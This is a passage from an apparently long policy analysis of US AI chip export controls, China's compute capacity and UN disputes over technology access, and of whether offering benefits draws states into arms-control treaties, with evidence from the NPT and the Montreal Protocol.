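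The size of the benefit also depends on the rules that applied before. Until January 2025, buyers in countries such as Brazil and Malaysia generally needed no licence for these chips. The framework capped sales to these countries and then offered to double the cap. The Biden administration could fairly say that it had made small orders easier where buyers already needed a licence. But for most countries in the middle group, the offer was partial relief from a new restriction, and a government might reasonably resent having to make promises to regain access it had just lost.

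### Withdrawal and the rules that followed

The framework's main requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

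The second reason matters to drafters because a published ranking shows each government which others got better terms. The Biden administration had presented the middle group's terms as a way to benefit from American AI, but Morrison Foerster reports that partners, allies and industry had protested. The NPT also ranks its members, but by a historical fact, whether they had carried out a nuclear test before 1967, and its civilian promises apply to all parties "without discrimination".

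BIS promised a replacement rule and then took eighteen months to formalise the withdrawal of the Diffusion framework. During that time, companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies had bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) stated that a sale to a company with a Chinese parent still needed a licence wherever the company was located, because that requirement predated the framework.

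The administration meanwhile relaxed one control on China itself. From 15 January 2026, officials would consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, case by case instead of presuming denial. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions that include sufficient supply for American customers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users. The change did not require China to restrain its AI programme.

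#### The November 2026 rule on remote use

A Chinese company can use chips it does not own by renting computing time in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and running its training there over the internet. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

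The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large Chinese customer's computing across several small sites. The requirement also applies if the operator takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

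The same rule affects countries other than its main target. It restores licence requirements for dozens of countries that the United States lists for security, missile or arms-embargo reasons. It also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there might divert chips. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government responded the next day, saying that Singapore was a "trusted international business hub" and that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. The government was asking American officials for details.

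American companies can still bring chips into the five countries without a licence if they meet certain conditions, including reporting by the exporter. A Thai cloud company therefore faces a licensing process that an American competitor in Bangkok can avoid. Thai customers may see little difference, since they can rent from the American company, but it will be harder for Thailand to build its own industry.

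The rule formally removed most of the Diffusion framework, including its higher caps for governments that signed arrangements. For the five countries, case-by-case decisions in Washington have replaced a published quota and a published way to raise it. Some may end up with more chips than the old caps allowed, but a government planning a ten-year investment now has less to rely on.

Trusted status can also lapse. The Biden White House had promised that universal status would be "enduring". *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an account of the January 2026 changes by the data-centre company Introl, reports that an older form of trusted status held by the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix for their equipment shipments had expired, and that they received annual licences instead.

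#### What Congress was considering

Congress was moving towards stricter controls in early December 2026. According to Introl, the House of Representatives had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rented chips under export law, by 369 votes to 22. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the AI Overwatch Act as the most important of the three. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

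None of this is law yet. If it passes, it will limit what American diplomats can offer, because a president who wanted to trade chips for Chinese restraint on AI would have to wait for the ban to end or get Congress to change it.

### The argument that suppliers need no bargain

The United States and its allies control most of the steps needed to make advanced chips, so they can slow a rival without its agreement, inspections, concessions or a vote. On this view, offering benefits would waste leverage, and offering them to China would give it what the controls are meant to deny.

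The most detailed recent evidence comes from Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has built a large campus of data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated the campus's computing power from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three appeared to be running, based partly on moving fans and what looked like water vapour in the images.

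Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger held about 113,000 chips, almost all of them Huawei's Ascend 910C, which performs about three-quarters as well as an H100. That gives the site the computing power of some 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

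The estimate has a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but even the top of the range is far below Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026) also find a large gap in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, which puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

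A limited supply of memory is one reason Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia quickly. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data fast enough, and export controls limit how much China can get. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could make for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. This is because Huawei's chips would by then do far less computing than Nvidia's with the same amount of memory.

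*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping tight controls on the H200. It estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

Together these findings show that controls can hold back a determined country that has never agreed to them. They do not show how much of the gap the controls caused, since Nvidia was far ahead of Huawei before 2022. Comparing single sites also exaggerates the difference between the two countries. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate that China will have over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds at the end of 2026, compared with 56 in the United States. However, much of China's capacity does not house powerful AI chips.

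### Substitution, workarounds and retaliation

Critics of denying chips to other countries reply that buyers then learn to manage without the supplier. Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and badly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But they can switch, with some difficulty, when Western chips are hard to get. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found that Chinese chips were already running popular models and starting to be used to train new ones.

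DeepSeek's experience shows that switching from Western to Huawei chips can be difficult, and that the situation changes quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its work on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed its next model. In December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek had announced a newer Huawei chip was handling substantial live traffic for one of its models.

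Substitution has helped China more than anyone else. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A country denied US chips therefore cannot simply order the same quantity from Huawei. This may change as Chinese production grows, which matters for any treaty that relies on controlling supply.

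Renting computing power abroad has so far been a bigger gap in the controls than making chips in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, puts the foreign computing power that China uses remotely at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By Cottier and Bye's figures, all the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 amount to about 690,000. The forecast came out three weeks before the new American rule, so the rise to 2.8 million may not happen. The 2026 figure still suggests that, four years after the controls began, Chinese companies got more computing power from foreign data centres than from Huawei's main chip.

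Smuggling is harder to measure, because nobody reports it and a chip sold legally in one country can move to another. BIS evidently takes the risk seriously, since it cited diversion as its reason for adding the five countries in November. Honest buyers in those countries now bear part of the burden of other people's smuggling.

China can also retaliate. According to SemiAnalysis, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said renewed sales of Nvidia chips to China were necessary to restart Chinese shipments of materials that American supply chains depend on. So even the strongest supplier may eventually end up bargaining under pressure.

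How far these replies succeed depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to limit one rival's computing power for a few years, the evidence favours the suppliers, who did this without consent and kept a lead in computing power despite the leaks. If the aim is to stop dangerous AI everywhere, the same evidence is less encouraging. The Diffusion framework, the guidance of May 2026 and the November rule were each meant to close a loophole that ran through a third country, and each depended on cooperation from that country's companies and probably its customs officers. These countries had promised nothing, and by November 2026 the United States was asking for their help while making it harder for them to buy chips.

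### The UN resolutions on peaceful uses

China has drawn on this resentment to win votes for General Assembly resolutions it sponsored in 2021, 2022 and 2024, titled "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". The resolutions draw on the right to the "fullest possible exchange" of technology, which appears in the NPT, the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Maletta and colleagues, the resolutions make two main claims about export controls: that measures against weapons of mass destruction should not limit states' right to cooperate in peaceful science and technology, and that "undue" restrictions are already doing so.

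The resolutions' language became harsher over time, but China's demands became milder. The first two resolutions expressed concern that undue restrictions persisted. The 2024 text describes them as increasing and includes "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". In 2022 China wanted governments to consider a new universal framework for export controls, negotiated at the UN, and the resolution called for supplier groups to be open to all states. By 2024 China had dropped the framework, and the resolution called only for the groups to be "transparent and inclusive" within their existing mandates.

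The softer demands may have helped win support, but diplomacy also helped. At a summit in Beijing in September 2024, China and 53 African countries jointly declared that international law gives every country "an inalienable right" to use technology peacefully. They also promised to support the next resolution.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
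| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

Abstentions fell by only eight, and 19 more states took part in the 2024 vote than in the first. Much of the growth in support therefore came from countries that had previously not voted.

Several supporting states belong to the supplier groups they are criticising. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and South Africa, all participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, voted in favour every time. Brazil moved from abstaining in 2022 to voting in favour in 2024, two years before the United States applied the new chip licensing rule to it. Argentina moved in the opposite direction and voted against. India and Mexico abstained.

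By 2024, more opponents said openly that China's grievance about chips had motivated the resolutions. They added that the real problem was China's policy of merging civilian and military industries, which makes it hard to believe that an export will stay in civilian use.

Maletta and colleagues think the resolutions mix up complaints that states should settle separately. The dispute over American chip controls, for example, belongs at the World Trade Organization, where China requested consultations in December 2022. They also want exporting governments to publish more about how they apply their controls, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let outsiders comment on its work. Better information would help with nuclear trade, where refusals seem to be rare, but it would help less with chips, because the United States openly intends to restrict China's access and statistics on refusals would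 only confirm that.

The legal claim in the Beijing declaration is also too broad. The three treaties protect peaceful uses of nuclear energy, biology and chemistry, and none of them gives a state a right to AI chips. A General Assembly vote is easy to cast and does not prove that a government would reject an AI treaty. But 105 governments are now on record against undue restrictions on peaceful technology, and they would probably cite the resolution against any draft treaty that restricts AI and offers nothing for civilian use.

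### Offers that ask for little restraint

Governments that restrict chip exports also want to sell AI abroad. The Biden White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and the Trump administration has the same goal. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for foreign markets, and selected projects can get help such as government-backed loans.

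The programme offers a country much of what it might hope to gain from a peaceful-uses clause, without requiring it to cap its training runs or admit international inspectors. But it is a sales programme in which the customer pays and American companies and officials choose the projects, and the export controls still apply. Membership of Pax Silica also depends more on political alignment than on restraint.

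China presents its offer as cooperation among developing countries. The General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote in July 2024. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and China published an action plan that called for shared infrastructure, open-source models and training for poorer countries. These aims are broad and specify no amounts that a recipient could claim. While Huawei is short of chips, China can deliver models and training more easily than hardware.

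The UN's proposals are the only ones that do not depend on a single supplier. A UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund in 2024. Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 to provide developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. At the 2025 price in the MIRI paper, that would buy about 96,000 H100s if no money went to buildings, electricity or teachers. This is less than a tenth of Colossus 2, but if shared carefully it could still transform research in countries that have almost no AI chips.

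Before the New Delhi summit, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggested in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that India might use its bargaining power, as OpenAI's second-largest market and an important one for Google, to demand better terms for poorer countries. They thought it could ask for access to the most advanced systems and for the means to develop its own. The summit ended with a voluntary declaration, which does not entitle India to either.

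The General Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue lets every government, including those that no supplier consults, speak about access, but it has no chips or money to distribute.

Wiaterek and Snoeij are sceptical of offers from the two leading powers. They compare benefit sharing to foreign aid as a tool of soft power and warn that it can leave recipients dependent on the technology of whichever side they choose. They point to earlier disappointments, such as countries that supplied genetic resources for medical research but usually did not receive the resulting products. They say less about how the rivalry helps buyers. A government courted by both powers can compare offers, and neither power will want to lose it by demanding strict limits on AI. This improves access in the short term but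 makes it harder for either power to ask for restraint.

### Open models and consumer services

Most people get access to AI from companies, without any diplomatic agreement. Anyone with a phone in a country that a company serves can use a capable chatbot, often for free. Not all of the largest services are American. Everlyn and colleagues count 345 million monthly users in China for ByteDance's Doubao alone. For a student or a small business, this kind of access may be worth more than a government programme, and it arrived much sooner than anything the BWC's parties have agreed about laboratory equipment.

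A health ministry that wants to depend on such a service has to consider that the company can raise its price, change the model or leave the country, and that the company's home government can order it to stop. Open-weight models avoid this problem because nobody can take back a copy that a country has downloaded. Recent Chinese releases such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are close to the best closed models. Developers of open-weight models ask for almost no restraint in return, and they could enforce little if they asked for more.

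Running an open-weight model still requires hardware. Everlyn and colleagues put Latin America's data-centre capacity at about 2 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. A Latin American government can download the same open model as anyone else but may lack the chips to offer it to millions of citizens. Chip controls could therefore determine how much use it gets from a free model. Access to future open models is also uncertain, because a developer that publishes its weights this year has not promised to do so next year.

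These channels weaken the simplest complaint against restraint proposals, that they would deny poorer countries AI altogether. People there already have a lot of access to AI, but they have no assurance that it will continue and too little computing power to build on it.

### Access to unreleased models

Governments have received access to frontier models that the public could not use, and at least once they have lost it. In the clearest case, partner countries lost and then regained access to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 on the US government's decision.

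A second kind of access is for testing. Since 2024, AI developers have let government institutes in the United States and Britain examine some models before release. This gives officials early warning of what a model can do, for example in breaking into computer systems. Testing access does not let a ministry use the model for its own work. Companies take part voluntarily, and most governments have no institute with the staff to run such tests.

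The Diffusion framework would have restricted transfers of advanced closed models' weights to recipients that the United States did not trust, and it would have set security standards for storing the weights abroad. The November 2026 rule abolished the export category that the framework had created for model weights. A foreign government that wants a closed model's weights now mainly has to persuade the developer, who has strong commercial reasons to keep them at home and offer monitored remote access instead.

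Little is publicly known about these requests because companies and governments rarely disclose requests for secret models, and quiet refusals go unreported. The Mythos episode is therefore weak evidence of how often governments are refused access. It does show that even fifteen chosen partners had no agreement they could invoke when another government intervened, and that countries outside that group had not been offered the model.

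## Estimating which states will join with and without benefits

Before signing an AI treaty, a government will compare the access it would have as a member with the access it already has. A simple sum can organise the comparison. A state joins when

S + B + P > C

where

- S is the security that the state gains only by joining,
- B is the value of the benefits open only to members,
- P is the cost of the penalties that it avoids by joining, and
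- C is the civilian gains that it gives up, plus the cost of inspections.

If the state wants the banned weapon itself, C also includes the weapon's military value.

Nobody can measure security and computing time on the same scale, so any calculation that combines them relies on guesses. It is still useful for spotting offers that look generous but give a state little reason to sign.

Suppose a country has no large data centres but plans to build some, and that S = 1, P = 2 and C = 5. Without benefits, joining is worth S + P = 3 and costs 5, so the country stays out. It joins only if B exceeds 2.

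Suppose the treaty offers computing time, but the country can get 60 per cent of the offered amount from commercial providers without signing. Only the other 40 per cent counts towards B. For that 40 per cent to be worth more than 2, the whole offer has to be worth more than 5, two and a half times what would be needed if the country had no other supplier.

Members could remove the outside option by forbidding their companies to serve non-members. The whole offer would then count towards B, and any offer above 2 would be enough. But a drafter who counts the lost computing time under B must not count it again under P.

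### Free riding

S includes only the extra safety a state gains by signing. It is easy to overestimate, because a small country would also be safer outside a treaty that restrained the United States and China. Economists call it free riding when a country benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. For a small state, S may be close to zero even if the treaty prevents a catastrophe.

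S is larger when other states make their restraint depend on whether the country restrains itself. For example, two rivals may each be willing to stop only if the other does. A treaty can create the same dependence by naming states that must all ratify it before it takes effect, so that any one of them can block the whole agreement. But this is risky. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 such states, and it is still not in force after thirty years because several have not ratified it.

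Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the NPT as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to pairs of rivals. Each rival would most like to be the only one with a bomb. The model uses z for the intensity of the rivalry, c for the cost of building a bomb, a for the payment for joining and d for the penalty for staying out. A state joins and disarms only if

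a + d ≥ z − c

If z is 6 and c is 1, for example, the payment and the penalty together have to be worth at least 5. In the terms used above, a is B, d is P, and z − c is the cost of restraint. The model has no S, because each state benefits from its rival's disarmament whether or not it disarms too. Each state can therefore free ride, and only the payment and the penalty can give it a reason to disarm.

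Verdier also explains why founders rarely make the same offer to every state. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten states would join for benefits worth 2 each, while an eleventh wants 8. A uniform offer that attracts all eleven requires benefits worth 88, but separate deals require only 28. Separate deals take longer to negotiate, so Verdier expects founders to rely on the treaty alone to attract states that give up little, offer extra incentives privately to those with more to lose, and exclude and punish those that would require the most.

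### Membership with and without benefits

The table lists approximate membership in late 2026.

| Regime | Members | Benefits for members | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | 191, counting North Korea | Civilian nuclear cooperation | Suppliers restrict nuclear trade, with an exemption for India |
| BWC (1972) | 189 | Cooperation in peaceful biology | No trade ban in the treaty |
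| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | Support for peaceful chemistry | Members may not trade certain listed chemicals with them |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 198, including the EU | A fund for developing countries | Members ban trade in the controlled chemicals |
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | About 146 | None comparable | No trade ban |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | About 125 | None comparable | No trade ban |
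| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | About 75 | Help for victims of nuclear use and testing | No trade ban |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | A say in export guidelines | Members decide whom to admit |
| Australia Group | 43, including the EU | A say in export controls | Members decide whom to admit |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Binds all 193 UN members | Voluntary assistance | No UN member can stay outside |

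The four treaties that promise substantial benefits each have at least 189 members, while the three without a comparable promise have between about 75 and 146. Wasil and colleagues conclude from the nuclear and chemical regimes that agreements use benefit sharing to encourage states to take part, and suggest that AI agreements could do the same.

Drafters seem to use benefits for this purpose, but the table cannot prove that the benefits work, because the treaties differ in too many other ways. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but most states had no plans to conduct any nuclear tests. The Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, so it adds little for a state that has since promised never to possess them. Joining the 2017 nuclear ban would require US allies to reject the nuclear protection they rely on, and a few more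 laboratories or training courses would hardly make up for that. The supplier groups are small partly because they choose their own members.

The 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners, civilians and the wounded in war, are a clear counterexample, with 196 parties and no promise of technology. A treaty can evidently become universal without material benefits if governments see the commitment as easy to keep or as protecting their own people. Any link between benefits and wide membership could also run the other way, since drafters who want every state to join may be more likely to include benefits.

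#### The Montreal Protocol before and after its fund

A better test would compare the same treaty with and without a benefit. The Montreal Protocol comes close, because its members adopted the treaty in 1987 and added the fund three years later. The original text already required trade bans against non-parties and gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the main ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India still stayed out. Both expected to need many more refrigerators, and they wanted money and technology to build them without those chemicals.

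In June 1990 the parties agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to substitutes. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The sequence suggests that the threat of trade bans was not enough to get these two countries to join, and that they joined because of the fund. But this is only one episode, and other things were changing at the same time. The evidence of damage to the ozone layer was getting stronger, and substitutes were becoming easier to buy. The trade bans also hurt more as membership grew, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with.

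Cheap substitutes also kept C low, since a refrigerator that uses a different chemical still keeps food cold. But an AI developer that has to stay below a training cap may have no other way to get the same capability, so a fund that covers only the extra costs of compliance might leave most of the loss uncompensated.

#### An obligation that no state had to sign

The UN Security Council can impose a duty on states that never agreed to it, so the condition for joining does not apply to such duties. For example, Resolution 1540 requires all states to enforce physical protection and export controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences.

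A binding UN Security Council resolution could oblige every government to protect the weights of dangerous AI models, for example. But any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution, so the Council could not restrain either of those two against its will. A resolution also would not fund customs officers or secure buildings, so poorer states might need help to carry it out even though nobody had to persuade them to join.

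### Why states joined the NPT

States joined the NPT at different times and under different pressures, so the treaty offers much more evidence than a comparison of membership totals. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts scholars' explanations into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, domestic politics and benefits that depend on membership. Herzog thinks more research is needed to choose between them and that several causes may operate at once.

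#### Rivals and security guarantees

In 2004, Way and Sasikumar examined many economic, security and political motives for ratification. According to O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, these included the combination of a dangerous neighbourhood with a defence pact, and that of advanced industry with high energy needs. Both are sensible to test, because a pact with a nuclear power can make a national bomb seem unnecessary, and an industrial country short of energy has more reason to want civilian nuclear trade.

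Verdier tested the contract model on data up to 2002 for 157 countries, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. Of the 157, 151 had ratified the NPT. Verdier used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor speeds up or slows down ratification among states that have not yet ratified.

| Factor | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| A defence guarantee from a superpower (outside the Rio Pact) | 71% higher |
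| A lasting rivalry with another state | 41% lower |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, an alliance in the Americas | 57% lower |
| Income per person well above average | 35% lower |
| Population well above average | 23% lower |
| US aid per person well above average | 4% higher |
| The years 1991 to 2002 | 131% higher |

"Well above average" here means one standard deviation above the mean. Larger and richer states could afford a nuclear programme more easily, which may explain why they joined later. States also appeared more likely to join once their neighbours had, as one would expect if their security depended on their neighbours' restraint, but the evidence for this was weaker.

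The result for security guarantees depends on treating Latin America separately. In Verdier's first model, which did not, guarantees had no statistically significant effect. Verdier had no ready explanation for why Rio Pact members were slow to ratify the NPT, beyond their "love-hate" relations with Washington. Another possible reason is that Latin America already had its own treaty against nuclear weapons, signed in 1967, so joining the NPT added less to its members' security.

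Ratification was also about half as fast between 1977 and 1991 as in the years before and after. Verdier attributes this to quarrels among nuclear suppliers, whose group did not meet for thirteen years. The quarrels made it easier for states outside the treaty to obtain technology, which reduced the penalty for not joining. But the recovery coincided with the end of the Cold War. To test the supplier explanation, Verdier had to remove the variable for the years after 1990, so the data cannot show how much each change contributed.

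None of Verdier's variables measures civilian nuclear help. The effect of Article IV would be hard to test with a statistical model in any case, because the article makes the same promise to every party, which leaves no parties without the promise for comparison.

#### Threats to cut off nuclear supplies

Researchers can also look for the effect of civilian benefits in diplomatic records. O'Mahoney used recently released documents to study Italy, Japan and South Korea, which all signed the NPT but were slow to ratify it. At first the United States did little to hurry them. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered that there be no "arm twisting". Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger even secretly let Japan know that they did not want it to ratify, because they hoped to keep China unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions.

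India's nuclear test in May 1974 changed American policy. Five days later, Kissinger ordered a review of the NPT that would consider whether to press other states to join. American officials then made Italy and Japan worry that their supplies of nuclear fuel and technology depended on ratification. They also reassured Japan, repeatedly and at several levels, that the United States now wanted it in the treaty.

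Canada was blunter than the United States. India had made the plutonium for its device in a reactor supplied by Canada, and Canada responded by making its export rules much stricter. It explicitly made ratification of the NPT a condition for supplying uranium to Italy and reactors to South Korea. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. O'Mahoney suggests that the United States was more cautious because it had more alliances to protect.

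Many scholars, including Way and Sasikumar, credited American pressure for South Korea's decision, but O'Mahoney concludes that the Canadian threat was responsible. If so, a middle-sized supplier without nuclear weapons can bring a reluctant state into a regime when it controls something the state needs.

These cases mix benefits and pressure. Canada threatened to withhold the kind of civilian help that Article IV encourages, and the threat worked because Italy and South Korea wanted that help. But the treaty's promise alone did not persuade them, since all three countries had gone years without ratifying despite Article IV. They changed their decisions when suppliers made membership a condition for supplying particular goods.

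Other research cited by O'Mahoney suggests that this was unusual. A 2009 study by Matthew Fuhrmann found that NPT members were on average no more likely than other states, and perhaps less likely, to sign nuclear cooperation agreements. A 2014 study by Dane Swango found no shared understanding during the negotiations that states were trading restraint for nuclear assistance. O'Mahoney disputes both as general conclusions, but the findings may be compatible. Most NPT members never planned to build a reactor, so an average over all states could hide a large effect on the few with ambitious nuclear programmes.

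#### Agreement between the superpowers

Pressure works less well if a state can turn to a rival supplier or protector. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that widespread nonproliferation was possible only because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce reluctant states. They add that the two powers could manage this only because most other states complied voluntarily under a grand bargain. They compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT, and found support for their theory's predictions.

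In Coe and Vaynman's argument, benefits play an important but indirect role. They might never persuade a determined holdout, but they can keep the number of holdouts small enough for the leading powers to deal with one by one. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), thinks that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He attributes the superpowers' cooperation more to their growing vulnerability to each other's weapons, and to Soviet fears about a nuclear-armed West Germany. His objection concerns why the superpowers cooperated and doesn't settle how much their cooperation achieved.

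Bell et al. (2023) also credit American military, economic and civilian nuclear strength with changing the incentives of states that were considering the bomb. They add that domestic political agreement made American promises credible over the long term. A supplier whose policy changes with each election would find it harder to influence other states with promises or threats.

#### Confidence that others will comply

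Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, doubts that American pressure can explain why states joined the NPT when they did. Kaplow argues that governments looked at how well the regime seemed to work, judging by its total membership, inspections, enforcement and record of cooperation. States were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons unless they expected others to do the same. Kaplow supports this with archival studies of Australia and Switzerland and a statistical test on membership.

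If Kaplow is right, strong inspections can attract members because they raise S, even though they also raise C. Negotiators often assume instead that they have to weaken a treaty to get more signatures. Verdier's results only partly fit Kaplow's argument. Ratification sped up after inspections and export controls improved in the 1990s, but Verdier found no sign that growing membership attracted other states.

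#### How much Article IV contributed

The evidence that security guarantees and pressure led states to join the NPT is stronger than the evidence that Article IV did. Guarantees predict ratification in Verdier's data, at least outside Latin America, and documents show that threats preceded ratification in three important cases. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that states that wanted alliance protection had to give up nuclear ambitions. No study described here isolates the effect of Article IV.

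The article could still have been useful. If the treaty had not promised civilian cooperation, a Canadian demand that Italy ratify first would have required restraint without giving Italy a lasting claim to fuel. Verdier also describes countries with peaceful neighbours and modest nuclear plans, such as Mexico, Peru and Senegal, that probably would have joined for much less than the NPT offered. Joining meant giving up little for them, so even a small benefit such as fuel for a research reactor could be enough.

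Civilian benefits may have to play a larger part in persuading states to join an AI treaty than they did with the NPT. A nuclear power can promise to defend an ally that has no bomb, but it is less clear what protection would replace a country's own advanced AI. Strong cyber defences and early warning of dangerous models would help with security, but they would not make up for lost economic growth.

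### Whether membership reduced the spread of weapons

A treaty with many members achieves little if they would have behaved the same way outside it. Researchers have tried to measure the NPT's effect by comparing members with non-members, but states chose whether to join. A government that never wanted a bomb could sign without giving up much. Another might have wanted one but signed under pressure, and a third might have joined under one leader and regretted it under the next. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that these three cases look the same in a list of members. All three governments also have a reason to say they never wanted the bomb.

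Of the 13 statistical studies CSIS counts, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The data are limited because few states have built nuclear weapons and governments hide when their programmes begin and end. Reclassifying a few cases can change a study's result.

In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for states choosing whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, given its circumstances. They then matched members with non-members that had similar characteristics and a similar estimated likelihood of ratifying, and compared how often each group sought nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

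CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical one so far, but not proof. Matching cannot account for differences that researchers can't observe, such as a secret wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that these hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Coe and Vaynman also conclude from their theory that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

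The NPT probably restrained some of its members, but these studies estimate the effect of the whole package, including the legal ban, inspections, the threat of sanctions and civilian access. A treaty with the same restraints but no Article IV might have worked almost as well on the states that joined, or fewer states might have joined.

### The states that stayed out

India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined the NPT. South Sudan became independent in 2011. The other three have nuclear weapons and would have to disarm before joining, so their C includes the full military value of their arsenals.

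Civilian nuclear help would not have addressed the reasons Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns for disarmament, attributes Israel's choice mainly to its wars with its neighbours. India said for years that it would forgo nuclear weapons only if other states gave up theirs, and its leaders called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Pakistan's main rival is India. A useful offer to these states would have had to address a neighbour's weapons or provide a great power's protection.

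Argentina, Brazil, Chile and South Africa held out at first but joined the NPT in the 1990s. Verdier writes that they received no incentives beyond those in or implied by the treaty. Their circumstances had changed, so they became willing to accept a burden that had once seemed too great. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine needed more, and gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic and security assistance.

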